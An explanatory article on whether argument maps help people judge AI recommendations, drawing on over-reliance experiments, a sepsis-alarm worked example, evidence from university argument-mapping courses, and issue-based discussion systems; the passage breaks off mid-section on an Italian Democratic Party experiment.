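# Do structured maps of disagreement improve human judgment when overseeing AI?

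## What a map of disagreement is and how to test whether it helps

A structured map of disagreement lists the claims in a dispute separately and shows which ones support or oppose each other. The most common form is the argument map, a diagram with claims in boxes and links that mark support or objection. Teachers have long used these maps to train students in reasoning, and groups have used them to keep track of long discussions. Researchers have recently tried using them to help people decide whether to believe an AI system.

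That person is the overseer, someone who must accept or reject an AI claim without being able to check it fully. An overseer who knows more than the system can spot its mistakes. One who knows less has to rely on the system's rationale (the reasons it gives for its answer), general knowledge, and the system's track record. A good track record encourages acceptance, because accepting everything is a decent policy when the system is usually right, but that policy lets every mistake through.

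Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured that pull in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They chose the questions so that a language model's direct answer was right on three and wrong on one. After talking with the model, participants chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers read a model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Afterward, they were more confident in the answer, even when it was wrong.

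### One recommendation, taken apart

Suppose an AI system advises a hospital to adopt a sepsis alarm. Sepsis is a dangerous failure of the organs brought on by infection, and the alarm is software that watches patients' records and warns staff when someone seems likely to develop it. The hospital's medical director is the overseer. An argument map of the AI system's rationale might begin like this:

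- The hospital should adopt the alarm.
  - Support: the alarm will catch most sepsis cases here early.
    - Objection: some patients fall ill before the alarm has the blood results it needs.
  - Support: earlier warning lowers deaths.
  - Objection: most alarms will be false, and nurses will lose time to them.

Maps of this sort have few parts. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns AI rationales into argument maps. These maps contain premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion, with one kind of link for support and another for objection. The diagram alone doesn't show which premises and conclusions the decision depends on.

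That requires the idea of a crux, which is a claim that would change your mind about the main question if you changed your mind about it. The same claim can be a crux for one person and not for another. If the director would adopt the alarm at any plausible number of false alarms, that number isn't a crux for her, even if she and the head nurse argue about it at length.

Cruxes also differ in kind. A factual crux is about what is true, such as how many sepsis cases the alarm catches in this hospital. A causal crux is about what would cause what, such as whether earlier warning lowers deaths. A value crux is about what matters and how much, such as how many false alarms one saved life is worth. Sorting them helps because each kind calls for different evidence, and people who mix them up can spend a long time collecting the wrong evidence.

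### What settles each crux

Hospitals can settle the factual crux by counting, provided the counting is done locally. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed one commercial alarm through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, setting it at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. With the alarm set this way, 13% of flagged patients at the University of Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a hundred-point scale, so a hospital that used another's setting could get very different results.

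The Michigan result also depends heavily on which patients were counted. The alarm is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases, which is probably closer to what a director means by the question.

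The wording of a factual crux can also make people seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of the same alarm, gives two figures for how often its warnings are right. The figure is 14.5% if one counts hospital stays, and about 4%, or some 24 false alerts for every true one, if one counts each prediction separately. Two committee members who each cite one of these figures don't disagree about the facts.

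Such counts can't show whether the alarm improves patients' outcomes. An alarm could catch every case and still save nobody, because staff had already noticed or because treatment an hour sooner made no difference. The director needs to compare patients with the alarm to similar patients without it. The best way to get similar groups is random assignment, in which chance decides which patients get the alarm.

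*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial in five Saudi hospitals. The researchers switched alarms on in 45 wards, a few wards at a time and in random order, and followed 60,055 patients. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 0.85 times as high with the alarm as without it. The raw death rates reported by Critical Care Reviews were almost identical, at 3.2% with the alarm and 3.1% without. The adjusted and raw results probably differ because the alarm months came later on average, and the trial ran from October 2019 into the pandemic, when the mix of patients changed. The evidence of a benefit therefore depends on the adjustment. The alarm also used a simple fixed rule rather than an AI model, so the director has to judge how far the result applies to AI.

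Other randomised evidence suggests the same effect, but more weakly. In *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025) pooled seven randomised studies, found in a search that ended before the Saudi trial appeared. The odds of death were 0.84 times as high with alarms as without, with a margin of error from 0.60 to 1.18, which is consistent with anything from a large benefit to a modest harm. They judged the evidence insufficient to recommend screening.

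Much of the enthusiasm for alarms comes from quasi-experiments, which compare groups that were not randomly assigned. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies and reports a relative risk of death of 0.81, with a margin of 0.71 to 0.91. Most of those studies cannot have been randomised, because Ein Alshaeba and colleagues found only seven randomised studies in any hospital setting. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found a similar pattern for AI systems: four of their nine studies reported fewer deaths, and three of those four were non-randomised. One compared patients whose alarms were promptly confirmed by a clinician with patients whose alarms were not. Prompt confirmation may be more common on well-staffed wards or when the illness is easy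 to recognise, and those patients might have done better even without an alarm.

The value crux is different again. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, treat it as an exchange rate between false positives and true ones. Their example is prostate biopsy. A doctor who would order a biopsy once the risk of serious cancer passes 10%, odds of 1 to 9, is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. They call this rate a preference, and it enters their formula for the net benefit of a test:

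net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *w*) ÷ number of patients

Here *w* is the weight of one false positive relative to one true positive, so the biopsy doctor's *w* is 1/9.

The Michigan figures work out to roughly 25 cases caught and 163 false alarms per 1,000 patients. Whether the alarm does more good than harm at these rates depends on how many false alarms the director thinks a caught case is worth. If she thinks it is worth nine, the false alarms cancel out the benefit of about 18 caught cases, leaving a net benefit of about 7. If she thinks it is worth only four, they cancel out about 41, which is more than the 25 caught, so the alarm does more harm than good.

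To estimate how many lives the alarm saves, we also have to resolve the causal crux of how often earlier warning prevents a death. Suppose it saves one in every 50 patients the alarm catches (an invented figure). Michigan's alarm would then produce more than 300 false alarms for each life saved. Better data could change that number, and could show how much nursing time or needless antibiotic use a false alarm causes. Whether 300 false alarms per life is too many would still depend on how much the director cares about saving lives, nursing time and avoiding needless antibiotics. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, object to built-in decision thresholds because patients differ in how they regard false alarms and missed cases. An AI system's recommendation to use the alarm relies, openly or not, on a judgment about how many false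 alarms are acceptable per life saved. A good map would put that judgment in its own box, where the director can replace it.

### Three claims about what maps do

People who favour mapping tend to say that it improves reasoning, and they can mean quite separate things by that.

One claim is that making maps trains people to reason. If so, hospital managers who take a mapping course should afterwards think better about many kinds of questions, even without a map. A second claim is that reading a map improves judgment of the claim mapped, so the director would make a better decision about this alarm after reading a map of the AI system's rationale. The third is that organising a group's discussion as a map improves the group's conclusions. The hospital's committee might do this with an issue-based information system (IBIS), which records a discussion as issues, possible answers, and arguments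 for and against each answer.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. Students who draw maps all term may gain from the practice, which a director with ten minutes to read someone else's map does not get. A committee may do better because a shared map stops members from repeating themselves, which does not help a lone reader. Each claim also needs a different test. A test of training should measure how well people reason without a map. A test of reading should ask people to make decisions about AI claims whose truth the experimenter knows. A test of group work needs an independent standard for judging the group's conclusion. Reading bears most directly on oversight, since an overseer typically gets a rationale that the AI system has already written.

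### Measuring an overseer's judgment

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. It doesn't show which mistakes a person makes, so researchers divide errors into two kinds. Over-reliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Wang and colleagues call these over-trust and under-trust. They measure over-trust as the share of wrong AI answers that a person follows, and under-trust as the share of right AI answers that a person rejects.

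The invented counts below show why both are needed. An AI system makes 100 claims, 75 of them correct, and an overseer judges them with and without a map.

| | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Right claims accepted | 69 | 60 |
| Right claims rejected | 6 | 15 |
| Wrong claims accepted | 20 | 11 |
| Wrong claims rejected | 5 | 14 |
| Over-reliance | 20 of 25 (80%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
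| Under-reliance | 6 of 75 (8%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Accuracy | 74% | 74% |

With the map, over-reliance falls by 36 percentage points, but accuracy doesn't change, because the overseer rejects nine more wrong claims and nine more right ones. Right claims are three times as common here, so a 12-point rise in under-reliance cancels the gain. An overseer who accepted everything would score 75%, higher than the accuracy in either column. Whether the map has helped depends on how bad each error is, so evaluating the map itself involves a value crux. If accepting a wrong claim could kill someone and rejecting a right one only causes delay, the right-hand column is much better.

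Recchia and colleagues' first experiment had a partly similar result. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking with it. They did better than the rest on questions where the model was wrong and, unlike the invented overseer, were not clearly worse where it was right. The experiment found no reliable gain in overall accuracy, but the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, and an improvement confined to those is hard to detect in the total.

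An overseer is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the claims they give an 80% chance of being true are true. Calibration is often summarized with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability a person stated and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and they reflect accuracy as well as calibration. In the same experiment, participants who saw both sides had a worse Brier score than the others (0.376 against 0.329). Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the others siding confidently with a model that was usually right. Deferring to an AI system can therefore improve scores on a measure like this as long as the system stays reliable. Some researchers use "calibration" more loosely. For example, Wang and colleagues' "trust calibration" refers to acceptance and rejection and doesn't involve probabilities.

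Researchers compare results from different tests using the effect size *d*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). If people with maps average 72 points, people without them average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.2. By convention that is a small effect, and Recchia and colleagues planned their first experiment to detect an effect of that size.

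### Choosing the comparison

To interpret the scores of people who used a map, we need to know what the comparison group received. If that group received nothing, the experiment tests the map's content and display together. A director who learns from a map that the alarm is unreliable in the first hour may well decide better, but she would have learned the same thing from a single sentence. To test display alone, the comparison group must read prose with the same content. Wang and colleagues generated maps and prose from the same underlying argument map, added headings and bullet points to the prose so that it resembled an ordinary chatbot answer, and randomly assigned 204 people to one format or the other, so any difference between the groups is due to presentation.

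That design may be too strict for some purposes. The prose comes from the map, so somebody has broken the argument into separate claims before either group sees it. If most of the benefit of mapping comes from that step, both groups receive it and the comparison shows no difference. Testing this would require a third group that reads the AI system's original, unsorted rationale.

We also can't assume that extra structure is harmless. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, half the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert to useful information. Ten other people who saw no AI answer also scored 73%, but the researchers recruited them separately, so this comparison is only a very small quasi-experiment.

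All these scores require a known right answer, so experimenters tend to use puzzles and exam questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own tasks are well structured, while real decisions often involve trade-offs between values. In the sepsis alarm case, a tester could check the director's estimate of the local catch rate and her reading of the trials. The tester could also ask whether she had noticed that it was up to her to decide how many false alarms to accept for each life saved, but would have no right answer against which to score the number she chose.

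## University courses in argument mapping

Most of the evidence that making maps trains people to reason comes from university courses in critical thinking, which teach students to judge whether the reasons given for a claim are good. Many of these courses use a few diagrams, but in some, students spend most of the term drawing argument maps.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder describes three kinds of exercise in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015). Students most often map the argument in a short text. They also map their own arguments and turn finished maps into prose. Mapping a text is harder than it sounds. Charles Twardy writes in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* that he needed more than an hour to map an argument by David Hume that he thought he understood well.

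### From a paragraph to a map

Students first find a text's conclusion and the claims that support it, then decide which of those claims work only together. For example, the argument "Socrates is mortal because Socrates is human" also needs the unstated premise that all humans are mortal, and neither premise supports the conclusion without the other. Students learn to draw the two under a single line, as one reason. Separate lines would mean that each premise would still give some support if the other were false. Twardy saw students mistakenly draw separate lines for such premises more often than they made any other mistake. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) lists the same mistake among the common errors in a seminar at Princeton.

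Unstated premises are easy to miss because readers fill them in without noticing. Teachers at the University of Melbourne, where van Gelder developed his course, gave students a mechanical check for them called the Rabbit Rule, after the trick of pulling a rabbit from a hat. Under this rule, every important term in the conclusion must also appear in each reason for it. Under a companion rule, each important term in a premise must also appear in the conclusion or in another premise of the same reason.

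Twardy's example is an editorial that calls for safe injecting rooms in Australia because such rooms reduce deaths from heroin. In words, his map looks like this:

- Australia should establish safe injecting rooms for heroin addicts.
  - One reason, made up of three premises that work only together:
    - The rooms will cut the death rate among heroin addicts in Australia.
      - Reason: they have done so in other countries, and Australia is relevantly like those countries (unstated).
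    - The rooms will not bring other significant social costs (unstated).
    - Australia should cut the death rate among heroin addicts if it can do so without such costs (unstated).
      - Reason: Australia should cut its overall death rate if it can do so without such costs (unstated), and cutting deaths among addicts would significantly cut the overall rate (unstated).

Only three of the eight claims are in the editorial. The mapper added the other five, including a causal crux (that the rooms would work in Australia as they did elsewhere), a value premise about which deaths a government should try to prevent and at what cost, and the claim that the rooms have no other serious drawbacks. Twardy points out that if a reader finds no grounds for the last claim, the map gives them no good reason to accept the conclusion.

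Adding premises is also risky, because a student can attribute too strong a claim to the author. Some of Twardy's students, mapping a text on cognitive bias, added the premise that people see what they expect. Twardy points out that this describes delusion. The author meant something closer to "people interpret ambiguous evidence to favour their own position," which makes the map more complicated and the argument better.

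Students need somebody to check their maps. The textbook chapter *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* notes that mapping software doesn't analyse texts or test whether an argument is valid. The software mainly makes maps easy to draw and rearrange, and the chapter cites the philosopher Maralee Harrell's work to support the point that students can manage without it. Model answers help only partly, because an argument often has more than one correct map and a student may not know which differences matter. In Twardy's course, the tutors had time to grade only two of the roughly six problems in each homework set. Van Gelder calls the shortage of skilled instructors a key obstacle to wider use of argument mapping.

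### The Melbourne gains

The Melbourne students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and end of a 12-week course. The test has 34 multiple-choice questions and a 45-minute limit. Scores rose by about 20%, which van Gelder converts to an effect size of about 0.87. That is about four more correct answers, assuming the standard deviation researchers usually use for this test. To make sure students tried both times, the better score counted for 5% of the final mark.

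The study had no control group, so students might have improved because they were a few months older, because they were at university, because any course in critical thinking would have helped, or because they had seen this kind of test before. Van Gelder designed the method, the software and the course materials, and also taught the course, so his enthusiasm might have caused some of the improvement.

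Twardy, a sceptic from nearby Monash University and an inexperienced lecturer, took over a class of about 135 students for a semester. They gained 0.72, about 90% of what van Gelder's students had gained. The gain evidently didn't depend on van Gelder's lecturing, although van Gelder still taught two of the nine discussion groups.

By 2015 van Gelder had collected 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester mapping courses in Australia, Europe and the United States, many of them unpublished. The published ones include work by Twardy, Harrell, the psychologist Christopher Dwyer and a Monash team under Sam Butchart. The average gain, weighted by the number of students, was about 0.7. It was 0.85 in the 15 courses where mapping was the main activity and students had plenty of homework and expert instructors.

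Van Gelder compared these gains with averages from other researchers' reviews to estimate how much the maps added. Alvarez had found a gain of about 0.11 from one semester of college. Subtracting that leaves roughly 0.6 for mapping courses in general and 0.7 for the intensive ones. A 2008 review by Abrami and colleagues found an average gain of 0.34 for critical-thinking teaching of all kinds, about half the figure for mapping courses. Van Gelder concluded that mapping was substantially more effective than critical-thinking teaching in general, but allowed that another specific method might work as well.

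This subtraction treats the two sets of students as if they had been in one experiment. They differed in age, ability, motivation and teachers, and the remainder includes the effects of those differences. A before-and-after gain also includes whatever the students would have gained anyway, which a study with a control group removes. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) breaks down a later review by Abrami's team by study design. The average effect was 0.39 in before-and-after studies, 0.33 in quasi-experiments and 0.30 in true experiments. Comparing a before-and-after figure for mapping with an average that includes controlled studies therefore makes mapping look somewhat better than it is.

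The choice of test could matter more. Cullen and colleagues cite research in which students on mapping courses took both the California test and logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The effects were a third as large on the LSAT questions. If that ratio held generally, the 0.85 for intensive courses would have been nearer 0.3 on the LSAT questions. Nobody knows why the effects differed, but Cullen and colleagues consider the California test a poor test whose two versions aren't equivalent.

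Comparisons within the California test avoid this problem. *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (Butchart, Forster and colleagues, 2009) collects several. Students in an introductory philosophy course at California State University, Fullerton gained 0.14 in a semester. Students gained 0.32 in a critical-thinking course at the same university, and 0.49 in a McMaster University course that used software with many quizzes and a few simple mapping exercises. The Melbourne courses produced gains of about 0.8. Maturity and practice at taking the test are unlikely to explain a gap that large, since the other students also got older and took the test twice. Differences in students, teachers and the amount of work could still explain a good deal of it.

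A large randomised trial would control for those differences, but van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had ever run one. Universities find it hard to set up two versions of a course, assign students to them at random, and keep the versions alike in everything except the maps.

### The Princeton seminar

Cullen and colleagues came closer, with a comparison group and the law-school questions. Between 2013 and 2017 they ran a seminar for first-year students at Princeton seven times, with 15 students each time. In weekly three-hour classes, students worked in twos and threes to map passages by philosophers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson and David Lewis. Three instructors went around helping but rarely explained the readings. Students also spent about five and a half hours a week on homework, in which they mapped new passages, revised their maps after comments at a help session, and received detailed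 written feedback. They filled in blanks in ready-made maps for the first four weeks and made maps from scratch after that. The researchers planned for at least ten hours of argument analysis a week.

Princeton's enrolment rules prevented random assignment, so this was a quasi-experiment. The researchers recruited a comparison group of 56 first-year students, focusing on those who had wanted to join the seminar but hadn't got a place. These students took Princeton's ordinary courses. Everyone answered one set of LSAT questions at the start of the semester and another 85 days later, with the order of the two sets randomized.

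On average, the 105 seminar students got 2.6 more questions right on the second test than on the first, while the comparison students got 0.48 more right. Cullen and colleagues report an effect size of 0.71, with a margin of error from 0.37 to 1.04. They equate the seminar students' improvement with the gap between the median scores at a top-10 and a top-30 American law school.

The 0.71 can't be compared directly with van Gelder's figures, because it divides the difference between the groups by the spread of the students' *gains* (about 3 questions), while van Gelder's figures divide by the spread of their *scores*. Dividing by the spread of starting scores at Princeton, which was 4.1 questions, gives about 0.5. The seminar students had also started lower, with 15.9 right against 17.4, and students who start lower tend to improve more. When Cullen and colleagues adjusted for starting scores,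 the seminar's advantage fell from 2.1 questions to 1.5, or a little under 0.4 of the spread in scores. That is still a useful result from one semester, on a test that looked nothing like the coursework.

Boggess and Bendit-Shtull later reanalysed the data in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study* and found that the seminar students had significantly lower scores on the SAT, the college admission test, than the comparison students. Cullen and colleagues had described the two groups as similar in ability. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull tried several ways to adjust for differences between the groups, such as pairing each comparison student with a similar seminar student. Their estimates of the seminar's advantage ranged from 1.38 to 1.66 questions, close to the original 1.5, though chance could explain the result from one method.

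They also found that an unrecorded trait could account for the whole effect if it made one of two otherwise similar students 1.6 times as likely to end up in the seminar. They don't consider that a large difference. For instance, students who felt weak at logical reasoning might have been keener to enrol and had more to gain. The recruitment method reduces this risk somewhat, because many of the comparison students had also wanted a place.

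In one semester, the researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with those of a new comparison group from a large introductory philosophy course, who wrote on the same topics after the same readings. A grader who didn't know who had written each essay or what the study was about scored the seminar essays and a random sample of 44 others for structure, accuracy and understanding. The seminar essays scored higher overall, with an effect size of 0.87 and a wide margin of error, from 0.26 to 1.48. The largest gap was in understanding, at 7.5 against 5.8 on a nine-point scale. This is weaker evidence than the LSAT scores because it comes from one class and one grader, and the comparison students weren't chosen for their interest in the seminar. Still, understanding someone else's written argument is closer to an overseer's job than answering multiple-choice questions.

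Cullen and colleagues say their design can't show how much of the improvement came from the diagrams. The comparison students received no special training in argument analysis, while the seminar students got maps along with small classes, three instructors, hard texts, hours of weekly practice and individual feedback. To isolate the effect of the diagrams, the researchers announced laboratory experiments in which beginners would learn argument analysis from either diagrams or prose, then answer questions about short arguments while looking at a diagram or a matching verbal description. Equal scores would suggest that the graphics add nothing. The 2018 article describes these experiments as under way and gives no results.

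### Practice or diagram

An older dispute about replication raises the same question. Teachers elsewhere who tried mapping often got smaller gains than Melbourne had. In a post on his website, van Gelder replied that they had left out the most important ingredient, practice. He wrote that his method consists of lots of practice using mapping software, and that teachers with tight budgets tended to keep the software and cut the practice. The method's later name, which Rider and Thomason (2008) use in *Cognitive and Pedagogical Benefits of Argument Mapping*, also emphasizes the amount of practice: "Lots of Argument Mapping Practice."

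The underlying theory comes from the psychologist Anders Ericsson's work on expertise. In *How are critical thinking skills acquired*, Van Gelder (2010) conjectures that people learn to think critically the same way they learn other skills, through much good practice on realistic problems. Good practice means exercises that get gradually harder, with guidance and prompt feedback.

If the gains disappear without practice, the practice itself may have produced them, and students might have done as well by analysing the same number of arguments in prose. Van Gelder answers that students gain more from an hour of mapping than from an hour of working with prose. The disagreement depends on this causal claim. A fair test would give two groups the same hours, texts and feedback, but give maps to only one.

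Butchart and colleagues came closest to that test at Monash, where they taught versions of one critical-thinking course in five successive semesters. They kept the content as constant as they could and changed the exercises. All the students took the California test before and after the course.

| Version of the course | Students | Average gain (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping exercises with automatic feedback | 43 | 0.45 |
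| Peer instruction | 40 | 0.40 |
| Mapping exercises without automatic feedback | 41 | 0.22 |
| Standard course | 65 | 0.19 |
| Exercises in open-minded thinking | 49 | 0.14 |

In the version with automatic feedback, students highlighted part of a text, labelled it as a conclusion or a premise, and saw at once whether they were right. The version without automatic feedback used the same software as Melbourne, but its students gained hardly more than those on the standard course. In peer instruction, which involved no mapping, the lecturer asked the class a multiple-choice question. If the votes were mixed, students spent a minute or two trying to convince a neighbour before voting again. Peer instruction did about as well as the best mapping version. On a second measure, the share of the possible improvement that students achieved, it did better, at 17% against 14%.

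This pattern is weak evidence that feedback and active work matter more than the diagram. Each version had only a few dozen students, who weren't randomly assigned, and the 0.45 has a margin of error of 0.29 either way. Butchart and colleagues say their samples are too small for reliable conclusions about the differences. Van Gelder could also point out that the students with automatic feedback spent only 5 to 7 hours on the mapping exercises over the semester, while the software at Melbourne had logged an average of 10.

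At Melbourne, students who logged more hours of mapping gained more, with a correlation of 0.31. So hours of practice account for about a tenth of the variation in gains, and some of that tenth may reflect motivation, since keen students probably practise more and also try harder on the final test.

Twardy suspects that the maps matter most. He expects that some ordinary courses, especially those built on formal logic, already match Melbourne's hours of practice without matching its results. This is a guess about other people's courses, as he partly acknowledges by adding, "I could be wrong." He also argues that drawing a map forces a student to decide how an argument's parts fit together, while writing a page of prose about it doesn't. That seems right to me as a description of the exercise, but it doesn't show that the skill carries over.

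Hitchcock (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, reports that traditional courses produced small gains and that the largest gains came mainly from courses built around computer-assisted mapping. But he also cites two reviews that point to a different approach, which doesn't require diagrams. In this approach, a specially trained instructor teaches critical thinking within another subject, using discussion, a problem to work on and coaching.

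Short laboratory experiments can hold practice constant more easily than a course can. *A critical review of argument visualization tools*, by Van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues, describes an experiment with a program called Belvedere. The experimenters randomly assigned students to three groups of 20. Working in pairs, the students sorted information about an unsolved scientific problem into data, hypotheses and the links between them. One group recorded its work in a table, another in a graph and the third in plain text. The groups didn't differ significantly on a later test or in their essays, though the table users did slightly better than the graph users, who did slightly better than the text users. The experimenters thought the students had spent too little time with the software to learn much from it.

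Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2012) ran three experiments that compared reading and building maps with outlining, summarising and plain reading. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of argument mapping in higher education, reports that in Dwyer's work, students who built either maps or hierarchical outlines remembered more than students who wrote summaries. An outline is indented text without boxes and lines, so the benefit may come from sorting the claims. The finding is also about memory, and students who remember an argument better may not judge it better.

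### What newer reviews add

*Charting the field* covers 45 new studies, with publications peaking in 2022 and 2023, but their designs have the same weakness as those of the early studies. The review classes 34 as quasi-experiments and none as randomised trials. Twenty-six studies had fewer than 50 participants. Outcomes ranged from standard tests and essays to course grades, and nine studies judged students by the maps they produced, which mostly shows whether people who practise mapping get better at it. The review concludes only that these tools are likely to help in limited, controlled teaching settings.

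*The Effects of Argument Visualization Tools on Higher Education Learning Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 14 studies, followed in May 2026. Fairleigh Dickinson University (2026), where one of its authors teaches, announced that mapping tools significantly improved critical thinking and academic writing, most of all among students learning English as a foreign language. The announcement includes no effect sizes. Also, if seminar students differ from their comparison group in several studies, pooling those studies won't remove the effect of those differences from the average.

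One of the new findings is that students gained most when the tools came with focused, step-by-step instruction, and less when teachers used them throughout a course. Van Gelder, by contrast, had found larger gains in more intensive courses. The two results may differ because they involve different skills. A language learner who maps an essay before writing it might benefit after a few lessons, while general reasoning takes longer to improve. Comparing short and long courses on the same test would help settle the question.

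### An overseer who has not taken the course

Even if maps produced all of the Princeton gain, the people who improved had spent a semester drawing them under expert supervision. A hospital could send its medical director on such a course, which would take about 120 hours of her time (ten hours a week for 12 weeks), plus the instructors' time.

The course would also leave part of her job untested. On LSAT questions, students work out what follows from the statements on the page, which they can usually take as given. The director has to decide whether to believe the statements she reads, often after an AI system has already told her the answer. None of the course studies measured over-reliance on an adviser. The Monash exercises in open-minded thinking came nearest, because they trained students to look for evidence against their own views. They produced the smallest gain in the table, but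 Butchart and colleagues note that such exercises affect people's dispositions more than their skills, so the California test may have missed the benefit.

Most overseers will have had no training in argument mapping, and Twardy's experience suggests that they may misread a map. He used maps in a third-year class that had skipped the usual three-week introduction. The students read about experiments that supported a theory, then drew the theory as a reason to believe the experimental results. They took "reason" to mean an explanation, but on these maps it means evidence. Most of them corrected the mistake within another map or two after he pointed it out, but an overseer reading an AI system's map alone has nobody to point it out.

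Confusing joined premises with separate ones could cause a more expensive mistake. A simple map of the sepsis recommendation lists two supports: the alarm catches most cases early, and earlier warning lowers deaths. A mapping teacher would join them, because catching cases early is a reason to buy the alarm only if earlier warning lowers deaths. A director who sees two separate supports might decide that the evidence on deaths is too weak, cross out that box, and still count the catch rate as a reason to buy the alarm. A note beside the two boxes, saying that neither supports the purchase without the other, would probably be enough to prevent this, so she wouldn't need a semester-long course like Princeton's.

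## Issue-based discussion systems and the Italian party experiment

Hospitals usually leave a purchase like the sepsis alarm to a committee. Its members have different knowledge and concerns, and they may not agree on what problem they are trying to solve. Werner Kunz and the planning theorist Horst Rittel devised the issue-based information system (IBIS) for such groups and presented it in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* in 1970.

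They had public planning in mind, such as deciding where a motorway should go. Rittel called problems like this "wicked". An engineer can write down what a bridge has to carry before designing it, but planners often discover what the problem is by arguing about solutions. The Electronic Labyrinth's *IBIS* quotes the computer scientist Jeff Conklin, who wrote that "the only way to really understand a wicked problem is to solve it." For example, residents may not realise how much they care about a footpath until somebody proposes a road across it.

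### Recording a meeting in IBIS

An IBIS record starts from a question, called an issue, rather than from a claim, as an argument map does. Kunz and Rittel called the answers to an issue "positions". Positions and the arguments about them can each raise new issues. IBIS also has links for less common relations, such as one issue being a more general version of another.

Suppose a doctor on the hospital committee proposes buying the alarm, because it would watch patients at night, when few doctors are on the wards. The head nurse replies that most alarms will be false and that nurses will stop answering them. The doctor suggests sending the alarms to a central team, which would phone the ward only about likely cases. The finance manager points out that the hospital would have to staff this team day and night. Somebody else wonders whether nurses could simply check patients' breathing and temperature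 more often, and then the meeting runs out of time. In IBIS, the exchange looks like this:

- Issue: How should the hospital catch sepsis earlier?
  - Answer: Buy the alarm.
    - For: It would watch patients at night, when few doctors are on the wards.
    - Against: Most alarms will be false, and nurses will stop answering them.
      - New issue: Who should receive the alarms?
        - Answer: A central team that phones the ward about likely cases.
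          - Against: The hospital would have to staff the team day and night.
  - Answer: Have nurses check breathing and temperature more often.

The last answer has no arguments under it, so readers can see that the committee never discussed it. Ordinary minutes would probably not have shown that. The record also shows how the problem changed as people talked, from whether to buy some software to who would respond to it. But IBIS has no rule for picking the best answer, so the committee still has to weigh the arguments itself.

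People first kept such records by hand. By 1987 a version ran on Apple computers, without graphics or a search function. Conklin and Michael Begeman then built gIBIS, a graphical version for Sun workstations.

Designers who tried these tools objected mainly to the work of classifying their thoughts while they were still thinking. If a committee member says "What about the night shift?", she may be objecting to the alarm, raising a new issue or proposing a different answer. She may not know which until she has talked for another minute, but she has to label the remark before the software can store it.

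One remedy is to have someone else do the sorting. According to Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015), earlier systems of this kind served only small groups and relied on a moderator to turn free conversation into entries. A moderator can do this for a committee, but not for several hundred people writing at once.

### Asking the crowd to do the sorting

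Mark Klein, a researcher at MIT, built the Deliberatorium to let large groups make an IBIS-style map themselves. He describes how it works on Management Innovation eXchange, a website about management. Users split what they want to say into single issues, ideas (the Deliberatorium's name for answers) and arguments, and put each one where it belongs in the map. Anyone who disagrees with a post must add a counterargument rather than edit the post. Only moderators can see a new post until they have checked its label and position. They don't check whether it is true.

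In the first large test, 220 master's students at the University of Naples spent three weeks discussing what use Italy should make of biofuels. They wrote nearly 2,000 posts, and content experts judged the resulting map remarkably comprehensive. About two thirds of posts had the right structure at the start and about 85% by the end. Most of the rest needed only a simple fix, such as relabelling an "idea" as an argument in favour, and two part-time moderators were enough.

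So most engineering students, at least, can learn the format quickly. But the test had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the students would have covered biofuels just as well in an ordinary forum. People also have to read and search the map to find where their point belongs. Cristiano Faria, who worked on a discussion site for Brazil's House of Representatives, wrote in a comment on Klein's article that this might put off those who have something to contribute but don't know the subject well.

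### Electoral reform, in two formats

A 2012 experiment with Italy's Democratic Party examined these questions. Italy's 2005 electoral law used closed lists, so people voted for a party's list and couldn't choose among its candidates. More than a million people had signed a petition for a referendum to abolish the law, but the court rejected it early in 2012. Meanwhile, the Five Star Movement, a new protest party, was winning support by organising online. The Democratic Party, an established party, became interested in online discussion too.

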